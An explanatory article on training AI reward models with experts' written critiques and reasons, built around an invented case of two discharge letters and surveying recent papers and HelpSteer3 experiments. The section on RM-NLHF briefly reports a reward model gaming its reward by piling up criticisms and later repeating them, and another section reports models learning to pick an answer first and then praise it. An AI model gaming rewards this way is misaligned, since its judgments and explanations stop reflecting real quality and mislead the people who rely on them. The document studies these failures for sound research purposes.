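# Expert critiques and written reasons as training data for AI

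## What a written critique records

AI companies pay experts to judge what their systems produce, and train later systems on the judgments. Usually the expert only picks the better of two answers. Some companies also ask for a few sentences on what is wrong with an answer and why it matters, which takes the expert longer and costs more. Whether the sentences are worth the extra money depends partly on what a model can learn from them. It also depends on how fully people who judge well can explain what their judgments are based on, a question psychologists and philosophers argued about long before language models existed.

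Machine-learning papers use "rationale", "feedback" and "explanation" for quite different things, so the terms are easiest to define with a single example.

### One judgment, five records

In an invented case, an 82-year-old woman has an irregular heart rhythm that can cause clots, and she takes apixaban, an anticoagulant (blood thinner), at 5 mg twice a day. When she comes into hospital with pneumonia, the team finds that her weight has dropped to 57 kg and halves the apixaban, because the full dose is too much for a patient of her age and weight. When she goes home, a language model drafts two letters to her family doctor. Letter A is short and orderly, but it advises her to "continue her usual medication" and omits the new dose. Letter B is longer and repeats itself, but it gives the new dose and the reason for it. A hospital physician reads both and prefers B.

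Omissions like this are also common in letters that people write. A review of the risks that discharge letters pose to patients, *A systematic literature review and narrative synthesis*, cites Langelaan and colleagues (2017), who examined more than 2,000 letters and found that about 60% lacked essential information, such as changes to medication.

The physician's judgment can go on file in five ways.

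| Record | What it is | What the physician leaves on file |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A record that an expert prefers one of two pieces of work, with no reason | B over A |
| Rubric | A list of criteria, which someone writes before seeing the work or for many pieces of work, with a score for each piece | Medication changes listed, with reasons? A no, B yes. Free of repetition? A yes, B no. |
| Critique | An expert's written account of what is good or bad in one particular piece of work | "Letter A reads well, but we halved her apixaban and nobody could tell from this. Her doctor will renew the 5 mg, and at 57 kg she may bleed." |
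| Error annotation | A mark on a stretch of text or a step of a solution, with the type of error and often its severity | "continue her usual medication": omission, severe |
| Justified preference | A comparison together with the expert's written reason for it | B over A, because A leaves out the apixaban change |

Studies often collect several of these at once. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had 22 physicians review two discharge summaries for each of 100 hospital stays, one written by a physician and one by a model, without knowing which was which. The reviewers stated a preference, scored the summaries for comprehensiveness, concision and coherence, and listed errors, giving each error a type and a rating of possible harm from 0 to 7. They preferred the two kinds of summary about equally, even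 though the model's contained more errors.

An omission has no stretch of text to mark, so the physician who annotates letter A has to attach the mark to a neighbouring sentence. She must then decide whether "continue her usual medication" is an omission or, now that the dose has changed, an inaccuracy. In a critique she can explain the problem instead. A justified preference is narrower than a critique because it only explains why B was chosen over A. If both letters give the wrong date for the follow-up visit, a critique of either one should mention the error, but the reason for preferring B need not.

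A critique is about these letters and this patient, as a comparison is, but it is in words, as a rubric is, so a reader can learn from it something that applies to other letters. Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), in *From Feedback to Checklists*, show how to turn critiques into a rubric. They took clinicians' free-text comments on AI-written notes from about 22,000 patient encounters, had a language model turn the comments into yes/no questions, and pruned the result to a checklist of 25. An example checklist in their paper includes a question on whether the note documents medication changes with reasons. They dropped every question that did not apply to all encounters, a rule that would remove apixaban, the 57 kg and the prediction about the family doctor's next prescription. A hospital could use the remaining general question on its next thousand letters, but nobody could work out from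 "medication changes: no" which drug was at stake, or that the danger was a bleed. A rubric is also limited to what its author thought of beforehand, whereas the physician can complain of something nobody had put on a list.

### How developers train on comparisons

A reward model is a model that developers train to predict which answers people judge better. In its commonest form, which Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, calls a scalar reward model, it is a language model with an added output that yields a single number for an answer. Developers fit it with a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two letters, the predicted probability that the physician prefers B is

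P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a predicted probability of 50%. Suppose the untrained model scores the tidy letter higher, with r(A) = 1.2 and r(B) = 0.4. The predicted probability of B is then 31%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the physician's actual choice. Here the physician chose B, so the loss is 1.17. Training adjusts the model to lower this loss, which raises the score of B relative to A. If the scores were reversed, the prediction would be 69%, the loss 0.37 and the correction smaller. Developers repeat this over many thousands of pairs.

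The correction does not refer to apixaban. Letter B is also longer and more repetitive than letter A, so this one comparison supports rewarding length and repetition as much as it supports rewarding the dose. Distinguishing the dose from length and repetition requires other pairs, in which a long letter lacks the dose or a short one includes it.

The model that writes the letters, called the response model here and the "policy" in reinforcement learning, then produces many drafts. The finished reward model scores them in place of the physician, and further training makes high-scoring drafts more likely. Developers can also skip the further training and keep the highest-scoring draft of several.

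### Reward models that write

A generative reward model writes a critique of the two letters before it gives its verdict. To train one on comparisons, developers have it produce several critiques with verdicts for the same pair and check each verdict against the physician's choice. They give credit for a match and adjust the model so that texts with above-average credit become more likely. Credit for a correct final verdict, called an outcome reward, goes to the whole text, including the critique, which nobody has read.

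Rewarding a model only for its final answer works tolerably well in mathematics, since bad reasoning seldom produces the right number. But when the model only has to choose the better of two answers, a random guess is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The reward model declares both factually correct and picks the right one for its structure, whereas the human critic had marked the other down for its historical errors. An outcome reward still gives the model full credit, which makes the bad critique more likely next time.

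A process reward is credit for the quality of the reasoning that led to the verdict. The name comes from work in which trainers score each step of a solution. A generative reward model's reasoning is its critique, which can be scored against an expert's. Wang, Wang and colleagues give 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a right one, plus a bonus if the model's critique shares enough of its main points with the human's. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, instead multiply the verdict score by the critique score. On the discharge letters, "B, because it is written in fuller sentences" would earn 1 if the scores were added and 0 if they were multiplied, because it shares none of the expert's points. The paper gives the example of a request for short advertisements. An expert preferred one of two sets and made four points, three against the rejected set and one against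 the preferred set. Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, agreed with the expert's choice, but o3 made three of the expert's four points, while o3-mini praised the emojis and made none of them.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, score critiques point by point. They first train a helper model on human critiques. For each pair of answers, this model lists the points a good critique should cover, then labels each one as matched, missing or incorrect in the critique under review. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect, the score is 2m / (2m + u + 2e). Two matched points, one missing and one incorrect give 4/7, or 0.57. If the incorrect point had been missing instead, the score would be 0.67, so getting a point wrong lowers the score more than leaving it out. They call the list a rubric, though it applies to only one pair of answers and is closer to a critique split into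 separate points.

### What the expert does not write

All of this treats the expert's sentences as the standard. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, gave the classic reason for doubt in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a face among thousands but cannot say how. For training data, tacit knowledge is whatever an expert can use in judging but does not or cannot put into words.

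In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes knowledge that people do not put into words from knowledge that they cannot. People may keep the first kind secret, or not realize that the listener lacks it. His examples of the second kind are bodily skills, such as balancing on a bicycle, and the social sense that people acquire only by living among others who have it.

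The physician may leave two things out of her critique. One is that the local practice renews prescriptions straight from the last hospital letter. She would mention this if someone asked, but she doesn't write it down because every colleague knows it. She may also feel that letter A gives a wrong impression of how ill the patient was, without being able to point to the words that do it. A better question or a longer form would bring out the fact about prescriptions, but pressing her about the impression might only get her to make something up.

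Processing also tends to remove these vaguer remarks. Wang, Liu and colleagues split the reasons in HelpSteer3, a public collection of comparisons with written reasons, into separate points. They kept points that rested on concrete evidence and filtered out generic subjective statements. That is sensible if the aim is a clean list, but it would probably remove "it reads as if nobody had met the patient". The bare comparison has an advantage here, because the physician's choice of B reflects everything that influenced her, whether or not she could put it into words.

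An overall judgment can differ from a set of scores for reasons the judge could put into words, not only because of tacit knowledge. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), clinicians scored 292 pairs of letters for completeness, correctness and conciseness. They also said, without set criteria, whether they would trust each letter in routine use. Median total scores were the same for physician and AI letters, yet both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physician letters and 85.3% of the AI letters. Mehri and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may have recognised the AI's style. But the scores clustered at the top of the scale, and the medians don't show that 20 AI letters scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness. Some of the distrust may have had reasons that the clinicians could have written in a sentence.

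### Four properties of a critique

A critique is *correct* when its claims about the work are true. For example, anyone with the hospital chart can confirm that letter A leaves out the dose change.

Faithfulness is harder to check because it concerns the physician rather than the letter. Her *stated reason* is what she says her judgment rested on. A *driver* is a feature of the case that changed her judgment, as an experiment or a statistical model can show. A stated reason is *faithful* when it names a driver. Suppose she writes that A omits the apixaban change. An experimenter could add the missing line to letter A and show the pair to similar physicians who have not seen it before. If they choose B as often as physicians shown the original pair do, the omission probably didn't drive her choice, even if it is real and serious. She may have preferred B because its length made it seem careful,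 then cited the medication list because the form asked for a reason and that one seemed respectable.

The test can mislead when letter A's omission and its brevity would each have been enough for a judge to reject it. Repairing only one doesn't change the verdict, so an experimenter who tests each separately wrongly concludes that neither mattered. This is one reason researchers vary many *cues* across many cases. A cue is an item of information that a judge may or may not use, such as the patient's weight or the length of the letter.

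Asking other people whether a reason is sensible does not show whether it influenced anyone either. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (2021) collects the instructions that earlier studies gave their annotators. In one of those studies, a second group of five people voted on whether each reason was reasonable. The apixaban reason would pass that vote unanimously, even if it had influenced no one.

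A written reason can also faithfully report why an expert made a choice and still be false. In a variation of the case, letter A does give the new dose in its last paragraph, but the physician stops reading before she gets there. She writes that she chose B because A omits the change, which is her real reason but is wrong about the letter.

Stated reasons are *complete* when they leave out no important driver. The physician may name the apixaban, which did move her, but leave out a stock phrase in letter A that also moved her because she associates it with machine drafts. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) describes a similar gap in text labelling, where a "rationale" is a set of highlighted words: an annotator marks one personal attack in a comment and leaves a second one unmarked. A physician who lists a dozen reasons may cover every driver but also include several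 things that played no part, so her list is complete but partly unfaithful. The "missing" label of Li and colleagues instead compares a model's critique with points learned from what people wrote, so a driver that nobody wrote down is hard to count as missing.

Critiques are *useful* when training on them improves a model on some measured task, which depends surprisingly little on the other three properties. The physician who chose B for its length and then cited the apixaban gave an unfaithful reason, but a model trained on it may well learn to report dose changes. Even her false complaint about the letter she did not finish might teach a model to put dose changes near the top, where a tired reader will find them.

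The opposite failure is more worrying for anyone who collects such data. Suppose the team halved the dose at the bedside and nobody entered the change in the notes given to the model. The physician's criticism of letter A is then correct, and may also be faithful and complete. But a model trained to produce the letter she wanted can't find the new dose in the notes, so it can learn to make up plausible dose changes. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, describe this danger in clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes. They estimate that in a collection of 30,000 encounters, more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one edit unsupported by the model's input. They undo those edits, along with changes that reflect one clinician's taste in layout or abbreviations, before training on the rest.

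## How much a reason can add to a verdict, in theory

A reason seems to give a learner more information than a choice does, and information theory can measure the difference in bits. A learner gains one bit when it halves the number of equally likely possibilities.

Suppose the physician who compares discharge letters always goes by a single feature. A learner starts with eight equally likely candidates for that feature, such as medication changes, length and tone, so identifying the right one takes 3 bits. The physician compares two letters that differ on all eight features, with four favouring each letter. When she picks B, the learner can rule out the four features that favour A and gains 1 bit. If she truthfully adds that she picked B for the medication changes, the learner gains the remaining 2 bits.

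In this example, a faithful reason narrows the candidates as much as two more comparisons would if someone chose pairs that split the remaining candidates evenly.

Now suppose that the feature she names is the real driver only 70% of the time, and that each of the other three is the driver 10% of the time. The uncertainty that remains after she gives her reason is

H = −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.36 bits

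The reason therefore adds 2 − 1.36 = 0.64 bits, less than one well-chosen comparison. Although only three reasons in ten are wrong, two-thirds of the information is lost because the learner can't tell which ones are wrong. At 25% accuracy, she names the driver no more often than a random pick from the four would, and the reason adds nothing.

A reason adds more information when there are more features to choose among. With 1,024 candidate features, the choice still supplies 1 bit and leaves 512 candidates. A faithful reason then supplies 9 more bits, and one that is right 70% of the time supplies about 5.4. Real letters differ in far more than eight ways, which is probably the best theoretical argument for paying for written reasons.

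The gain also depends on what the learner has already learned. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) proposes using expected information gain to decide which kind of feedback to ask a person for. In its simulations, demonstrations were the most informative feedback early on, but comparisons were more informative later, when the learner only had to fine-tune. Something similar should hold for reasons. Once the learner has narrowed the options to two candidates, a reason can add at most 1 bit, and a comparison can add just as much.

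The advantage can be much larger when feedback shows where a piece of work goes wrong. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) study a learner that receives feedback on its attempts but never sees its score. In one example, the learner has to find a hidden solution of L steps, with S options for each step. They measure difficulty by the longest possible series of attempts in which the feedback on earlier attempts does not determine the score of the next one.

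| Feedback on an attempt | Difficulty grows as | With 10 options and 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all the steps are right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 |
| What the first wrong step should have been | L | 5 |
| The whole solution | constant | 1 |

The last column shows only the rough scale, because the formulas leave out constant factors. A learner told only "wrong" may have to try every combination, whereas one told where the first error is can fix one step at a time. This example depends on the feedback being correct about the work, not on the critic's motives.

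### Reasons that experts make up afterwards

The example of the eight features assumes that what the physician writes depends on what led her to choose B. But she may instead reread the letters, knowing that she chose B, and write what any sensible physician would say in favor of B. Later sections cover how often people do this.

Call her real criteria θ, the two letters x, her verdict v and her reason r. If she composes the reason from the letters and the verdict alone, then

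P(r | x, v, θ) = P(r | x, v)

By Bayes' rule, the learner's beliefs about her criteria after reading the reason are

P(θ | x, v, r) = P(θ | x, v) × P(r | x, v, θ) / P(r | x, v) = P(θ | x, v)

These are the beliefs it held before. Given the letters and the verdict, the reason is independent of her criteria, so it adds exactly 0 bits about them. A colleague who had the letters and knew the verdict could have written it for her. The reason may still be correct about the letters.

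Counting how often stated reasons name the real driver of a choice doesn't show whether those reasons add information. Suppose that medication changes drive 70% of choices like this one and that the learner already knows it. Suppose also that physicians cite medication changes every time, because that is the respectable reason to give. Their reasons are then faithful 70% of the time but add nothing, since they would have written the same sentence in the other 30% of cases. The 0.64 bits came from reasons that varied with the driver. Most experts probably fall between these two cases, because they partly remember what bothered them and have a good idea of what they ought to say.

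One reply is that the objection only concerns this physician's own criteria. To write a plausible defence of B, she has to draw on what physicians in general expect of a discharge letter, so a model that has not yet learned that a new anticoagulant dose belongs in the letter can learn it from her defence, however she really chose. Strictly, the proof applies only to a learner that already knows the profession's standards. For any other learner, the defence is evidence about those standards, and indirectly about her criteria, to the extent that she shares them. Learning the common standards may be all a hospital wants from the model. But a company that pays an expert rather than a competent trainee is presumably paying for her judgment beyond those standards, and a made-up reason contains none of it.

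The other reply is that a count in bits assumes an ideal learner, one that draws every conclusion its data allow. A real model with little data does not, and a reason may help it by narrowing the search. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) in effect tested this in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*. They had language models write reasons for existing comparisons, showing them both answers and the verdict. These models had no access to the people who had made the choices, so the objection applies in full. Just and colleagues then trained response models to favour the preferred answer and also to reproduce the reason. With the reasons, training needed as little as a third of the comparisons. A narrower search is a likelier explanation than the writing model passing on its own knowledge, because the reasons also helped when the same model wrote them and trained on them.

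Their mathematical analysis is less helpful here. It measures how much a reason helps to predict the verdict, and a reason written after the verdict usually reveals it. One of its conditions for saving data is that little uncertainty about the reason remains once the verdict is known. A verdict carries at most 1 bit, so a reason that closely meets this condition can carry hardly more than 1 bit in all and can convey little about a detail such as apixaban.

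### When a model can use an explanation

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, distinguish three ways to use an explanation in training. A model can learn to write it, a model can take it as extra input, or training can use it to constrain what the model learns. They chose the second approach. For each new case, their system looks up explanations of earlier cases and adds them to the input.

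They tested this on an artificial task. Each case is a string of 20 numbers, and the answer depends on whether one particular number occurs more often than another. A code at the start of the string determines which two numbers to count. For example, if a string begins "962 1", the model has to compare how often 80 and 40 occur. The explanation lists the numbers that go with the code. With 5,000 training strings and no explanations, the model got fewer than 65% of the answers right, where guessing would give 50%. With explanations, it got more than 98%. With ten times as many strings but no explanations, it got only 87%.

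Hase and Bansal point out that a model could in principle learn what each code means from the strings and answers alone. The explanations helped because the model no longer had to work out those meanings. This is good evidence for the reply that reasons narrow the search, although the task was designed in a way that favors it.

On three collections of real sentences with human explanations, the same method produced no significant gain. The differences ranged from −0.35 to +0.63 percentage points. On one of the three, doubling the number of training cases without explanations from 5,000 to 10,000 raised accuracy by 1.28 points.

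They suggest that at least one of six conditions failed there:

- The explanation must help the model infer something that it can't easily infer from the case itself.
- Some easily computed feature must link the explanation to the new cases it bears on. When Hase and Bansal removed the code from the strings, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%.
- The explanation must be relevant to cases other than its own.
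- The model must be able to read the explanation correctly, or to learn how.
- The part of the system that answers must work tolerably well before the part that looks up explanations can learn.
- The look-up must also start out reasonably good, or the part that answers can't learn to use what it finds.

Developers can check these conditions only by training models with and without the explanations and comparing the results. Hase and Bansal did this and still could not say which condition had failed. None of the six conditions is about faithfulness, because the explanations in the artificial task are true by design.

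Hase and Bansal also tested whether explanations help when two features always occur together, as when the long discharge letters are always the ones that give the new dose. In their number task, the pair that mattered and an irrelevant pair always agreed during training, and the explanations did not lead the model to rely on the right pair. They conclude that an explanation can show which feature matters only if the model already knows how to interpret it, which was an assumption in the bit-counting example. Their model, RoBERTa, dates from 2019, and current models read English criticism far better. Hase and Bansal expected that improvement, but they also expected larger models to need explanations less, because they would already know more.

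### From remarks to weights

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, describe how a learner can turn ordinary remarks into estimates of what a person values. A program first scores how positive a remark is, as a number ζ. It then works out which features of the situation the remark is about, as a list f. The model assumes that

ζ = f · w + noise

where w holds the teacher's weights, one for each feature. After every remark, the learner updates its estimate of the weights by Bayesian linear regression.

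The features in f depend on the remark. "Good job" is about everything the learner just did, so f covers all features of that behaviour. "You should have gone to the living room" is about an action the learner didn't take, so f covers the features of that action. "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" names the feature itself.

Their settings show how much it helps to name a feature. The learner starts with a standard deviation of 5 on each weight. General praise is like a bare verdict on a letter. If the praised behaviour involved five features equally, the praise lowers the standard deviation for each of them only to about 4.5. A remark about one feature alone lowers the standard deviation for that feature to 0.7.

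Sumers and colleagues tried the method in a game in which a teacher sent chat messages to a learner collecting coloured shapes. A version that took the messages literally earned 34.7% of the highest possible score on average. A version with two added assumptions about how people talk earned 42.8%, close to the 44.3% of human learners, who could also see their score. It assumed that people who mention a feature without judging it mean to praise it, and that features they don't mention are not useful, so it marked those down after every message.

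Other work also learns from what people choose to say. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), a user watches one robot movement and says how to change it. The learner infers that the user prefers the changed movement both to the original and to the changes that other remarks would have produced, so one remark yields several comparisons. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) treats the features people choose to describe as the ones that matter. It assumes that a program can match each description to the right feature, but describes this as hard in practice.

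Treating silence as a sign that a feature doesn't matter assumes that stated reasons are complete. That is reasonable in a game with nine kinds of object. But a physician who feels that letter A gives a wrong impression of the patient, and can't say why, would mention only the apixaban, and a model trained under this rule would learn that the impression doesn't matter. The game also nearly guarantees that the remarks are faithful, because Sumers and colleagues gave each teacher a set of values and displayed it on the screen. The experiment was a fair test of the program that interprets the remarks, but it can't show whether people describe their own values as accurately.

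In that game the weights stay the same from one round to the next, but in the theoretical appendix to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* they can change with every case. In a factual question, for instance, accuracy should weigh far more than politeness. Wang and colleagues describe an answer by its scores z on several dimensions of quality, and its overall merit is w · z, where w is the set of weights for that case.

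This affects the earlier calculation, because two more comparisons can replace a reason only if the same feature decides the physician's choice each time. If medication changes decide this case and tone decides a letter to a bereaved family, other pairs reveal little about what mattered here. Her reason may then be the only evidence, though it also reveals less about the next letter.

The appendix sorts reward models by how they handle the weights. A Bradley-Terry model can credit a feature that is common among preferred answers even where it is irrelevant. Another design takes the dimensions and weights as inputs, much as a rubric would supply them, and fails in open-ended tasks where nobody can list them beforehand. A generative reward model is supposed to state them in its critique c before it gives its verdict l:

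P(c, l | x) = P(c | x) × P(l | x, c)

Here x stands for the question and both answers. An outcome reward bears only on the second factor, a process reward on both.

This is a classification with formulas rather than a proof, and the argument for the process reward assumes that the human critique states the dimensions and weights that actually decided the verdict. Wang and colleagues do not defend that assumption. Their list of gaps between theory and practice includes the cost of good critiques and the errors of the program that compares critiques, which was right in about 86% of 49 hand-labelled cases, but not the possibility that people misreport what influenced them. Their training gains, which a later section describes, don't settle whether the assumption holds, because critiques that only taught the profession's standards could also produce gains.

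### Mistakes that do not average out

The proofs of Xu and colleagues rest on three assumptions. Two of these are that the learner can work out how good an action would be if a given account of the task were true, and that it can tell whether that account fits the feedback. Developers can test both by running the learner on tasks with known answers.

The remaining assumption is that the feedback is unbiased, which means that on average no false account fits the expert's words better than the true one. Occasional mistakes are compatible with this assumption and do no lasting harm, but habitual ones can. If physicians regularly cite the medication list when the letter's length decided their choice, the learner settles on the wrong account of their judgment, and more data of the same kind only makes it more confident. Whether this counts as bias depends on whether the aim is to model the physicians'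 judgment or to identify what a good letter needs, since the medication list may be a better guide to the latter than their actual choices are.

Sanjoy Dasgupta and Sivan Sabato have studied learning from a teacher who names a feature that separates two cases with different labels, but who may break the rules in any way on some cases. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) shows that one way of handling these exceptions gives no useful guarantee when the number of possible features is unlimited. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) presents algorithms whose worst-case limit on the learner's mistakes rises in proportion to the number of exceptions, where the earlier limit rose with the square. Such a guarantee is useful if experts misstate their reasons in 2% of cases and of little use if they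 do so in half, and theory alone cannot establish the actual rate.

An experiment could test whether experts' reasons add information about their criteria beyond what their verdicts provide. A physician would give reasons for some of her choices, and a colleague who had only the letters and her verdicts would write reasons for the same choices. The researchers would then check which set of reasons better predicted her choices on new letters. If her own reasons did no better than her colleague's, they would have added nothing about her criteria that the colleague could not work out from the letters and verdicts.

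## Training experiments on reward models

Published training experiments test whether a reward model judges better when it learns from people's verdicts and reasons than when it learns from the verdicts alone. This is easier to answer than whether the reasons reveal an expert's own criteria, which the experiments mostly leave open.

The idea is older than reward models. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had people label film reviews as positive or negative and highlight the passages that justified the label. For each highlight they made a copy of the review with that passage deleted, and required the classifier to be less sure of the copy than of the original. If w is the classifier's list of word weights, x the original and v the copy, a positive review had to satisfy

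w · x − w · v ≥ μ

for some margin μ. Reviews with highlights produced more accurate classifiers than the same reviews with labels only, and the three suggested that highlighting might be a better use of an annotator's time than labelling more reviews.

Highlights show where the evidence is, and a classifier that weighs words can use them directly. A written reason such as "We halved her apixaban and nobody could tell from this" has to be interpreted first, and in the recent experiments a second language model does this.

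### The HelpSteer3 data

Four projects from 2026 rely on HelpSteer3, a dataset that NVIDIA researchers published in 2025. It contains more than 40,000 comparisons of model answers, covering general conversation, code, science and engineering, and languages other than English. Several people judged each pair, and each wrote reasons for their judgment. NVIDIA looked for annotators with relevant training for the technical questions and fluent speakers for the other languages.

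Wang, Liu and colleagues call the data expert-annotated, which is true of some of it. Li and colleagues drew 12,000 examples from HelpSteer3. Of these, 2,717 concern code and 1,536 concern science and engineering, but 5,816 are general conversation, which has no obvious experts.

The annotators' majority vote decides which answer counts as better. This checks their verdicts but not their reasons, since two annotators can agree that B is better while both are wrong about why. Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that asking for reasons is partly a check too, because people who must justify a verdict weigh the answers more carefully. For their own test set, they also dropped critiques that split into fewer than three or more than seven points, because these were often clearly poor. They compared 93 of the split critiques with the originals and found them accurate, but this only shows that the splitting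 worked. Nobody tested whether the written reasons had influenced the annotators' verdicts.

### Rewarding agreement with a human critique

Wang, Wang and colleagues call their method RM-NLHF. They first measured how often a model reaches the human verdict with a critique they consider flawed. On HelpSteer3 pairs, this happened in 26.1% of the correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, 33.6% of those from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44.2% of those from RM-R1, a small specialised reward model with 7 billion parameters.

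To train on this, they need a number for how well a model's critique agrees with a human's. A language model, GPT-5 mini, reads both critiques and extracts the core arguments, meaning reasons strong enough to decide the choice on their own. Precision P is the share of the model's core arguments that the human also made. Recall R is the share of the human's that the model made. The similarity is their harmonic mean:

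F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the human found a fatal error, such as a serious factual mistake, that error counts as the human's only core argument. The missing apixaban dose in the discharge letters example would surely qualify. A reward model that names the omission and one other decisive reason has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. If it names the omission and two others, its F1 is 0.5.

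The reward for a piece of output is then

- −1 if the format is invalid,
- 0 if the verdict is wrong,
- 1 if the verdict is right and F1 is 0.5 or less,
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and F1 is above 0.5, where λ is at most 1.

So the critique with three decisive reasons earns no bonus, although it found the one thing that mattered to the physician. A wrong verdict earns nothing, however good its critique, because wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques. When Wang, Wang and colleagues also gave the bonus to wrong verdicts, accuracy fell.

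An early version of the reward used recall alone, and the reward model learned to game it by producing many criticisms to raise the chance that some would match. Replacing recall with F1 stopped that, but in long training runs the model began to repeat the same criticism over and over. GPT-5 mini now has instructions to check for repetition first and give repetitive critiques a zero.

Most preference data has no critiques. In the main training run, 36,255 of the 164,062 pairs had them. Giving the bonus only on pairs with a human critique, and rewarding the verdict alone on the rest, did worse than never giving the bonus. Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the inconsistency between the two kinds of reward. They therefore use the pairs with critiques to train another model, the MetaRM, which supplies the bonus on the other pairs. It takes the question, both answers and the reward model's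 critique as input, and predicts the reward that a comparison with a human critique would have produced. The MetaRM has to be updated throughout training, because the reward model's critiques change and a MetaRM fixed at the start becomes steadily less accurate. When the researchers hid half of the HelpSteer3 critiques, training with the continually updated MetaRM did about as well as training with all of the critiques.

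Adding the critique bonus to training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average across seven benchmarks by 1.9 points, to 63.4%. The paper's reported averages suggest a larger gain, from 61.6% without the bonus to 64.8% with it, because the second average leaves out a benchmark on which the model did poorly, while the first includes it. The gain was 3.2 points on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, and 0.4 on LitBench, a test of literary preferences.

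A result on programming is more impressive. A small model wrote up to eight solutions to each problem in HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming problems, and a reward model picked one. Running the code shows whether the chosen solution works, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. The small model alone solved 77.1% of the problems. When the outcome-only reward model chose among two, four and eight solutions, the share solved was 76.3%, 75.8% and 75.0%. With the critique-trained reward model, it was 77.0%, 81.0% and 86.0%. The difference at eight solutions is 11 points, or 18 problems. On a set of mathematics problems, the difference was only 1.6 points.

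### Splitting critiques into points

Wang, Liu and colleagues compare critiques point by point and multiply the result by the score for the verdict. Li and colleagues call this method RC-GRPO. The model has to list its reasons in order of importance, and the critique score is their average precision. Suppose the physician made four points and the model's first and third reasons match two of them. Precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the score is (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the same two reasons had come second and fourth, the score would be (1/2 + 2/4) / 4 = 0.25.

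Compared with training on verdicts alone, RC-GRPO raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average score on RM-Bench and JudgeBench from 76.8% to 82.9%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 80.3% to 84.6%. Both benchmarks use pairs in which one answer is verifiably right or contains a planted error, so the gains reflect more than agreement with people's tastes.

In the same experiments, when training rewarded only the model's verdicts and not its critiques, the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. The model had apparently learned to choose an answer first and then praise it. When the critique score was added to the reward, the share was close to zero. Training on the critique score alone also failed, because the model's verdicts stopped following from its reasons.

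It is less clear how far the tendency to give human-like reasons carries over to new domains. After training with human reasons, the 30-billion-parameter model recovered 37.2% of the human annotators' points on HelpSteer3, up from 25.1%. On creative writing, with different annotators, the share rose only from 23.9% to 25.3%. Training on verdicts alone lowered it there to 16.8%, so the human reasons mainly prevented a loss in the new domain.

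### EnGRICH

For EnGRICH, Li and colleagues use 60,000 pairs of answers, of which 12,000 have human critiques from HelpSteer3 and 48,000 have only verdicts. The helper model scores the reward model's critiques point by point. One part of it lists one to five key points for each pair, much as other projects distil rubrics from inline comments, and the other part marks the critique against that list.

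For the two discharge letters, the list might contain these five points:

- Letter A leaves out the new apixaban dose.
- Letter A's "continue her usual medication" would lead the family doctor to renew the old dose.
- Letter B gives the new dose.
- Letter B gives the reason for it.
- Letter B repeats itself.

Suppose a reward model prefers B because it gives the new dose and A doesn't, and adds that B is admirably concise. Two points match, two are missing and one is incorrect. By the formula given in the first section, the score, which the paper calls Keypoint-F1, is

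(2 × 2) / (2 × 2 + 2 + 2 × 1) = 0.5

EnGRICH adds half of this score to the 1 point for a correct verdict, so the critique receives 1.25. If the verdict had been A, the critique would have received 0.

The score counts only errors about points on the list. If the model also falsely claimed that letter B gets the patient's allergies wrong, a point that isn't on the list, it would still receive 1.25.

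EnGRICH also uses the marks to help the model correct failed critiques. The model writes eight critiques for each pair, and training compares their rewards with the group's average. If all eight verdicts are wrong, all eight rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing. EnGRICH then shows the model the key points and where one of the critiques went wrong, and lets it try again without revealing the right verdict. If the new verdict is correct, the new critique replaces the failed one.

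Li and colleagues trained two models and reran the earlier methods on them, so their results are the best comparison available. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks, in percent.

| Training | Data | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating the human critiques and verdicts | 12,000 pairs with critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Preferring its own judgments with right verdicts to those with wrong ones | 60,000 verdicts | 65.8 | 66.9 |
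| Outcome reward | 60,000 verdicts | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RC-GRPO | 12,000 pairs with critiques | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 verdicts, 12,000 with critiques | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 verdicts, 12,000 with critiques | 69.2 | 70.3 |

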